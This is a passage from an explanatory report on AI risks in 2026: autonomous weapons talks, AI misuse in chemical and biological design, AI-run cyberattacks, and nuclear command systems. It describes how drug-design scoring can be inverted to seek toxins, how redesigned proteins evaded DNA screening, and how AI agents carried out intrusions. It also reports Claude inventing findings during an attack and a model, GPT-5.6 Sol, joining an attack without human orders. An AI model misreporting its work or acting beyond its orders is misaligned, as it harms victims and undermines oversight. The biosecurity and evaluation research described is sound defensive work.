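The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed about how far the military should trust AI with weapons. Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which it considered current models too unreliable to control. President Trump banned Anthropic from federal contracts the day before the war began, according to Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, an opinion piece hostile to Palantir. According to headlines on SpaceWar, the government then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a senior robotics executive at OpenAI resigned over OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon.

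Claude remained in use in the war at first despite the ban, because it was built into Maven. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents, while Military Times reports that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. If Military Times is right, Claude was closely involved in the kind of decisions that mattered at Minab, though there is no public evidence that it was used in targeting the school.

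Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would not have prevented either use, because people still approved the strikes. OpenAI's deal also showed that one company's refusal may achieve little when the customer can turn to a rival.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement by the end of that year.

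The United States and Russia opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Opponents of a new treaty argue that existing humanitarian law, which applies to these weapons, is enough. Any one country can block a decision under the convention, so wide support could not secure a treaty. More than 95 countries backed a treaty during the conference, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, and 163 had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

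The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will develop an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 will recommend whether the agreement should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference gave no immediate mandate to negotiate one.

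Supporters could instead negotiate through the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In the 1990s, governments took a similar approach to landmines, agreeing a ban outside the convention without the United States, Russia or China. That ban still made landmines less acceptable, but if the largest producers of autonomous weapons ignored a treaty, many of the most capable weapons would remain unregulated.

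The Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. These restrictions might require closer human supervision of systems such as Patriot in automatic mode. They would probably not apply to Maven, because it recommends targets and people decide whether to attack.

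## Misuse of chemical and biological design software

The main worry with software that designs drugs and proteins is deliberate misuse, whereas the Patriot crews and the planners of the Minab strike killed people by mistake. There is no public record of an attack with an AI-designed chemical or virus, so the evidence comes from researchers who have tested how far an attacker might get.

### The toxic-molecule experiment of 2022

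The American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals looks for new medicines with an AI program, MegaSyn, which normally proposes molecules that could work as drugs and penalises those likely to be toxic. For an international security conference, the company's researchers tested how such software could be misused by rewarding predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, on a 2015 Mac, the program produced about 40,000 substances, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons and many were new. Fabio Urbina, the study's lead author, found it surreal that the output looked so much like the company's usual work.

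Programs of this kind usually combine a generator, which proposes molecules, with a scoring model, which predicts their properties and steers the generator towards higher scores. In simplified form:

score = predicted benefit − w × predicted toxicity

The weight w reflects how much the designers care about safety. When w is positive, toxic molecules score badly and the search moves away from them, but a negative w makes the same search move towards them. The company did not have to teach the program anything new, because a model that can identify toxic molecules well enough to avoid them can also be used to find them.

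The researchers made none of the molecules, and they withheld the operational details. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer-drug research, explains that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but not that any of the new structures was toxic. Many of them are probably less toxic than predicted, because a program that searches a huge number of molecules for the highest scores will also pick out the ones whose toxicity the scoring model has most overestimated.

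King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a wake-up call for companies that use AI in drug discovery. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, was less impressed, arguing that the world already has more than enough chemical weapons. This objection seems largely right. Attackers who can make a known agent gain little from a new one, and those who can't would find an untested molecule even harder to make. New molecules would be more useful to a government whose weapons chemists could make and test the best candidates.

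### Viruses with AI-written genomes

Biological design tools are models trained on proteins or genomes. One type, the genome language model, learns to continue a sequence of DNA letters much as a chatbot learns to continue a sentence. Evo 2, one of the most advanced, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

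In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* quotes one of them, Brian Hie, as saying that nobody had generated an entire genome with AI before. They started from ΦX174, a very small virus that infects bacteria. They synthesised nearly 300 designs and obtained 16 working viruses, according to CAS, a chemistry information service. King, Driscoll and colleagues used an electron microscope to confirm that one of the 16 packaged its DNA with a protein from a distant relative (*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*).

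The work had a medical purpose. A mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had evolved resistance to ΦX174, which a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not do. But in its August 2026 coverage of the work, Drug Target Review noted that the ability to design and build whole genomes also raises serious security concerns.

Designing a human pathogen would still be much harder than designing these viruses. About one design in 19 worked, and ΦX174 has only about 5,400 letters. If a genome twice as long were like two such designs that both had to work, about one in 350 would succeed, and at four times the length, about one in 120,000. This model is crude, and better design tools would improve the odds, but CAS makes the same general point that the number of designs researchers must build and test rises far faster than the computation needed to generate them.

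Testing would also be much harder. The Stanford team could test its viruses on dishes of bacteria, but the only sure way to learn how well a new virus spreads among people is to infect people. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which anyone had designed a new human pathogen with AI and shown that it worked. They also point out that an unfamiliar sequence is not dangerous in itself. A pathogen that could do great harm would need several traits at once, including the ability to spread efficiently.

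General AI models are starting to do some of this design work. The same review cites experiments in which Claude, working autonomously, designed new proteins that bound to their targets in the laboratory. The distinction between specialised biological tools and general assistants is therefore less clear than it was in 2022.

### Whether DNA screening catches redesigned toxins

Most laboratories that need a piece of DNA order it from a company. Many of these companies screen orders by comparing them with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. This screening works less well if AI can redesign a toxic protein so that it keeps its function but its sequence no longer resembles known ones.

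Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins could get past the screening software that DNA companies use. They generated more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The software was inconsistent and missed thousands of them. The researchers then developed updates with four DNA-synthesis companies, according to *The Paraphrase Project*. GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

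The 97% detection rate applies to the variants that the researchers thought most likely to work like the natural protein, which are also the ones that matter most. The fix was less effective on the others. The sequences were only computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. If a flagged order leads to an investigation, a 3% chance of going undetected is poor odds for an attacker. The bigger uncertainty is whether a fix for the design tools of 2025 will work against later ones.

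Able, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Sequence Similarity* that screening should consider what a sequence would do as well as what it resembles. This is harder because it requires software that can predict function and more laboratory work on which functions are hazardous. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, one independent expert also described predicting future proteins of concern as a significant challenge.

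### From a design to mass death

An attacker who has a design for a chemical or biological weapon still has to obtain materials, produce the agent, test it and deliver it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, trained scientists and its own chemical plant when it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack injured thousands of people and killed more than a dozen, which was far from mass death. The cult also tried to make biological weapons but apparently killed nobody with them.

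The chances of success at each step multiply. If an attacker has a 10% chance at each of the five steps, counting design as the first, the chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. Software that made the design step certain would raise this to 1 in 10,000, while an assistant that doubled the chance at every step would raise it to about 1 in 3,000. These numbers are invented, and the steps are not independent, because a team that is good at one is probably good at others. The example still suggests that modest assistance with every step could help an attacker more than a perfect design tool.

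Of the misuses discussed here, designing a contagious pathogen is by far the most plausible route to a catastrophe, because a pathogen can reproduce and spread from person to person, whereas the deaths from a chemical weapon are limited by how much of it the attacker can make and spread. If each person infected with a virus infected two more, one case would lead to about a million new ones in the twentieth round of infection, unless immunity, changes in behaviour or medicine slowed the spread.

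An attacker would not need a new virus. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* notes that scientists have known for more than 20 years that viruses can be rebuilt from synthetic DNA. The design of a known virus already exists, so the question is whether a general AI model could help an attacker with the remaining steps.

### How much general AI models help

Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone. Early evidence of uplift was weak. In a classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots named possible pandemic pathogens within an hour, but *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that the exercise had no control group. OpenAI then tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement that was not statistically significant. In a RAND exercise, attack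 plans made with AI did not differ significantly from those made without it.

By early 2025 the models contained far more knowledge. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026). The post's writer had co-authored the largest laboratory trial so far, which was designed to test whether such knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work.

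Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory for their study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Without being taught how, the participants attempted tasks that modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

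Before the trial's results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Like the trial's designers, the people surveyed expected AI to help a great deal.

| Share completing all the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
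|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people succeeded with AI and five without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On less demanding measures, AI users did better. They got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so in fewer attempts. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, calls this a positive trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

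One explanation for the disappointing result is tacit knowledge, skills that people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this view. But a later analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

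A more knowledgeable model would help beginners only a little if they failed because they lacked manual skill, but a more accurate one could help them a lot if they failed because the model gave them wrong information. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in the trial. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that people have overstated the tacit-knowledge barrier, and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Beginners may still fail with accurate guidance, but this analysis weakens the reassurance from the 2025 trial.

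AI already gives a clear advantage in work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across eight sets of tasks. (Its headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy rose a little over threefold.) AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, possibly because everyone had received the key research paper, which suggests that some of AI's help lies in finding the right literature.

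Laboratory robots could make it easier to produce in the lab what someone has designed on a computer. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a robot followed instructions written by an OpenAI model and assembled DNA correctly. An attacker would still need access to such a robot, and its owner could check what customers ask it to make.

The most recent evidence is inconclusive. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small trial in which novices used either a pre-release version of the model Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial covered only one pathogen and included no laboratory work.

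Comparing a new model with an existing one is a sensible way to judge what its release would add, but it doesn't measure how much risk has already built up. If each of five successive models gave 1.3 times as much help as the one before, each increase might seem too small to matter, but the fifth model would give 3.7 times as much help as the model that preceded all five.

Most of these studies also tested beginners, who may not be the most dangerous users. Someone who has taken a university biology course can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Chan and colleagues expect organised groups to gain more than lone attackers because groups can pool skills and equipment. They also single out insiders, who can bypass many of the checks. The FBI concluded that a US government scientist carried out the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, which killed five people. A laboratory trial with trained biologists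 would be more informative than another with beginners, though running it and publishing the results would be more sensitive.

The hands-on steps still seem to be the main barrier for beginners, but it would be unwise to rely on this for long. The trial's evidence covers only models that are now more than a year old, and nobody has shown that these steps are also the main barrier for people with training.

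### Restricting data and tools

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. The makers of Evo 2 excluded viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability with further training, so this safeguard makes misuse harder without ruling it out. It also hinders medical research, because vaccine researchers need models that work well on human viruses. During the Covid pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict how the virus might evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines.

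Toxicity is a harder problem because a drug company could hardly remove its software's ability to predict it. The company uses those predictions to keep dangerous drugs away from patients.

Developers can also limit who uses a tool, for instance by running it on their own servers and checking users' identities. This slows down legitimate researchers and may exclude those at small or poor institutions. It is also too late for many existing tools, because a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. A survey of 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries, cited by Chan and colleagues, examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

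### Screening DNA orders

Screening avoids some of these problems because it applies to the physical product, whichever model the customer used. Screening has mostly been voluntary in the United States. The government issued its first guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal funding, but a 2025 executive order set that requirement aside, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

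A replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026. Federally funded life scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, and report suspicious orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says the policy takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

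The policy does not cover private buyers who take no federal money. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to. Two bipartisan bills in Congress deal with screening, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law that covers every supplier.

Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to add heavily to the workload of biosafety staff at research institutions.

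Screening also costs suppliers money. They have to investigate flagged orders, and nearly all of these will be harmless because attackers are so rare, just as nearly all missile alarms are false. If one order in a million came from an attacker and the software wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, staff would have to investigate about 10,000 innocent orders for each malicious one. Gammack, writing from a DNA company's point of view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, says that screening delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, while a rival that skips it may win the business. This competitive pressure explains why companies are asking the government to regulate them.

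*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that put the benefits of screening at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. If an attack were a quarter as likely as assumed, and the benefits fell in proportion, screening would cost slightly more than it was worth. But the costs are modest, and preventing a single pandemic would save many times as much.

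Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates, security experts and DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies can easily support screening because most of the burden falls on DNA suppliers. That doesn't make it a bad idea, but it doesn't replace safeguards on the models. A separate American policy on high-risk biology, issued in July, does call for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

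American rules reach only part of the market. About 34% of the world's DNA-synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which suggests putting screening on the agenda for talks between the two governments. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and says that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers.

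Even near-complete screening would leave open some routes to a dangerous pathogen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that screening was only one measure among many. She also wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

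## Cyberattacks carried out by AI on human orders

Malicious software works as soon as someone has written it, and some of it can copy itself, whereas an attacker with a design for a dangerous biological virus still needs a laboratory to make it. AI agents can now do most of the work of breaking into a computer network, but NotPetya, the best precedent for an attack that got out of control, did not use AI.

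### NotPetya, 2017

In June 2017, hackers took over the servers that a small Ukrainian company used to send out updates to its accounting program. Many firms doing business in Ukraine used the program to file their taxes. The hackers used these servers to release the NotPetya malware, which spread from computer to computer without further instructions. It hit more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine and reached 64 other countries by the end of the first day, according to Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M*.

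NotPetya effectively destroyed its victims' data, as Fortune (2018) explained. It looked like ransomware, which scrambles files until the victim pays, but paying was useless. A foreign company could lose its whole network because one office in Ukraine ran the accounting program. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million, and ports closed around the world. The drug maker Merck lost $870 million, and the White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

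Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage from NotPetya was in Ukraine. But six large foreign companies alone reported losses of about $2.3 billion, so the 80% probably refers to infected computers, not money.

Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that NotPetya had infected Russian computers too. This is weak evidence of its innocence, because the attackers could not have kept NotPetya inside Ukraine. It spread through any connection it found, including company networks that cross borders, and nobody could recall it. The harm in Ukraine was misuse, but the harm to Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, was an accident if the attackers did not intend it.

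Maersk came close to a much longer outage. It kept about 150 copies of the directory its network needed to run, and these copies constantly updated one another. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. The copies protected Maersk against the failure of any one machine, but not against a fault that could reach them all. Maersk used the surviving copy to rebuild its network in about ten days.

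### The espionage campaign of 2025

An AI agent can choose each step based on what it has just found, unlike NotPetya, which nobody steered after its release. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

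The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, from mapping the networks to sorting stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could supervise roughly 25 to 30 intrusions at once.

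Claude's errors made the operation less efficient. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some outside researchers doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces other defenders would need to look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, found it hard to believe that the attackers got so much more out of the model than other users could. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rival open models regulated.

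The complaint about the lack of published evidence is fair, since Anthropic did not name the victims either. The estimate of Claude's share of the work is also uncertain, because Anthropic could see what Claude did but not everything the operators did without it. The group succeeded against a handful of about 30 targets, mostly with freely available tools, which does not suggest that AI had made it unusually dangerous. But these doubts mainly concern how much the AI achieved in 2025, and later models are far more capable.

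### What the strongest models could do by December 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish in tests by Britain's AISI. Nobody was defending the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the 32-step attack, which would have taken a person about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, that version also completed a second simulation, which was built around industrial control equipment and also had nobody defending it.

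AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation called Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In results published on 1 December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

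A real attack would be harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake let the model start further inside than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

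Even a low success rate would matter at these prices. If an attempt on a real network cost as much as the median run, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts. If 2% succeeded, the attacker would control about 120 networks.

Models also find new flaws in real products. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges involving current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model that took part in the Hugging Face attack without any human order, solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and a mobile phone. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and in separate tests it was hardly better than Sol at avoiding detection. An attacker who wants to stay inside a closely watched network for weeks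 may therefore gain less from Astra than the other results suggest.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a group of technology companies, in a scheme called Project Glasswing, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that before a public release it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to test them on a less risky model. Willison thought limiting access was reasonable because it gave trusted teams extra time to prepare.

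The delay lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, and offered Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. AISI's results partly support this, since GPT-5.5 took over the first simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the original Mythos Preview. Both models could still be dangerous, and their similar results mean that defenders get only a short head start when one company holds back its model.

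In September, OpenAI also restricted a model, Astra. OpenAI said Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Developers can enforce such limits only while a model stays on servers they control. In July, AISI found that recent downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Haigh expects downloadable models to match Astra during 2027.

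### Weaknesses in cryptography

A flaw in a common encryption method could expose much of the internet at once, not just the users of one program. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

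Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check that an update really comes from the software's maker. Secrecy matters mostly for espionage. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. If the update check failed, the damage could be more sudden, because attackers who could forge a maker's signature might be able to install malicious software on a huge number of machines by disguising it as a genuine update. There is no public evidence that the new weaknesses would allow this.

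Replacing the vulnerable methods will take years in some places. Owners of some equipment cannot change how it checks signatures after they buy it, so they may have to replace the hardware, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is probably true if rivals have similar models or soon will. But the research also produces findings that could be stolen, and a thief who obtained them would not need a powerful model.

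### What would turn an intrusion into a catastrophe

Most intrusions end in theft, extortion or temporary disruption. In late November 2026, an attack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some online services down. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that prime minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, although investigators had not confirmed this. Pension and benefit payments continued as normal. Stopping those payments for weeks would have been far more serious, because millions of people depend on them for food and rent.

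Attackers can do physical damage if they reach the computers that control machinery. In October and November 2026, hackers took over refrigeration systems in hundreds of European shops and spoiled tons of food. They set freezers in Sweden and Estonia to 50°C, and some French units caught fire, according to Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*. There was no evidence that AI was involved. Many of the systems were old models from one Danish supplier, Danfoss, so rival supermarket chains had the same weakness.

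The same kind of access to a water plant or power station could kill people, though operators can often limit the damage by taking over manually. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by going to substations and working the switches by hand.

Manual repair becomes much slower when many sites fail together:

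days to repair = (sites × hours per site) ÷ (technicians × hours worked per day)

A butcher in Athens needed a technician for two hours to regain control of one refrigeration unit, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). At that rate, 500 technicians working ten-hour days would need 20 days to fix 50,000 sites. If the attack destroyed equipment, the supply of spare parts would limit the pace of repairs. A large power transformer often takes more than a year to replace.

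Self-spreading code is the likeliest way for one attack to reach that many sites. NotPetya could use only the few methods that its authors had given it, so it stopped at networks where none of them worked. An AI-driven attack could look for a different weakness in each network. In a simple model, the average number of further organisations that each compromised one infects is

R = c × (1 − (1 − v)ᵐ)

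where c is the number of other organisations it connects to, v is the share of organisations with any one flaw, and m is the number of unrelated flaws that the attack can use. If c is 5 and v is 10%, an attack that uses one flaw has an R of 0.5 and dies out. With ten flaws, R is about 3.3 and the attack keeps spreading until it starts to run out of new victims. Its ability to adapt could therefore turn a local incident into a global one.

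The most capable models currently need expensive servers, so code spreading through ordinary office computers would have to contact a model running elsewhere, and whoever ran those servers could cut off its access. This would be harder if the attackers ran a downloadable model on their own servers.

Few attackers want a catastrophe. Criminals usually want to be paid, and governments fear retaliation. But an attack can do more damage than intended. NotPetya did most of its foreign damage to companies that the attackers had little apparent reason to target, and an AI agent might also go beyond its orders. As attacks become cheaper, more people will be able to do serious damage by accident, and more of the few who want a catastrophe will be able to cause one.

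### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

AI companies argue that the same skills help defenders. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter urging organisations to use a "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that had built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). A two-week exercise at AISI provides some evidence that these skills do help defenders. Staff used leading models to search a test copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let attackers impersonate other users.

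Defenders also have an advantage because a software maker can search its code before release, and one fix can protect every customer. If makers remove flaws faster than they add them, attackers will eventually have less to find.

However, a fix protects only the customers who install it. The main flaw that NotPetya used was one Microsoft had fixed more than three months before the attack. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days to do so. A published fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw is.

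Suppose half of all organisations install a fix within a certain time, half of the rest do so in the next period of the same length, and so on. The share still exposed then depends on how soon attackers can use the flaw:

| Time for half of organisations to install the fix | Still exposed if attackers need 30 days | Still exposed if attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 32 days | 52% | 98% |
| 7 days | 5% | 91% |
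| 1 day | Almost none | 50% |

If AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a vulnerability from 30 days to one, even organisations that patch within a week lose most of their protection. This is why the NCSC now recommends patching within hours.

Defenders find it harder than attackers to move fast because they have to keep their systems running. A hospital cannot let an AI agent change its network at night if the change might shut down the pharmacy, while an attacker rarely cares about breaking something. Dave Chismon of the NCSC called this an "inconvenient truth" and warned that automated defence might struggle to keep up, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Rushed fixes can also do serious harm, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

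So far, attackers seem to be using AI mostly against neglected systems. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but these exploited old weaknesses and differed from earlier attacks mainly in their speed, persistence and low cost. One security company counted 8,105 computers running automated attack frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some may belong to legitimate testers, since the frameworks began as security-testing tools.

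AI will probably help defenders more than attackers where one company maintains the software and can update every copy quickly, as with browsers and large cloud services. It will probably help attackers more where equipment is old and nobody updates it. Such equipment includes many of the machines that could hurt people, because pumps, substations and hospital scanners can stay in use for decades.

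The refrigeration attacks show how slowly the owners of such equipment can react. The first wave hit France in mid-October, but nearly 5,000 Danfoss systems were still exposed to the internet in the week before the November attacks. A different company counted nearly 1,000 after those attacks. Danfoss no longer issued updates for most of the systems affected in France, so even a model that found every flaw in them could not have supplied an official fix. The butcher in Athens switched off the Wi-Fi connection to the refrigeration units.

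## Automated nuclear retaliation and AI advisers in simulated crises

A system for automatic nuclear retaliation is useful only if it keeps working after its owners are dead, so it must be hard to disconnect. The Soviet Union designed one in the 1980s but probably settled for a version that left the final decision to a few officers. There is no public evidence that any country has let a machine launch nuclear weapons on its own. AI is more likely to influence nuclear decisions as an adviser, and researchers have tested how language models act in simulated crises.

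### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet commanders feared that a surprise attack would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. In 1980, press accounts of a secret US directive suggested that American forces would target Soviet leaders and command posts early in a war. In 1983, Pershing II missiles began to arrive in West Germany. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party defence official, said the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible targets were the leaders in Moscow. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records his view as part of a series of interviews for the Pentagon.

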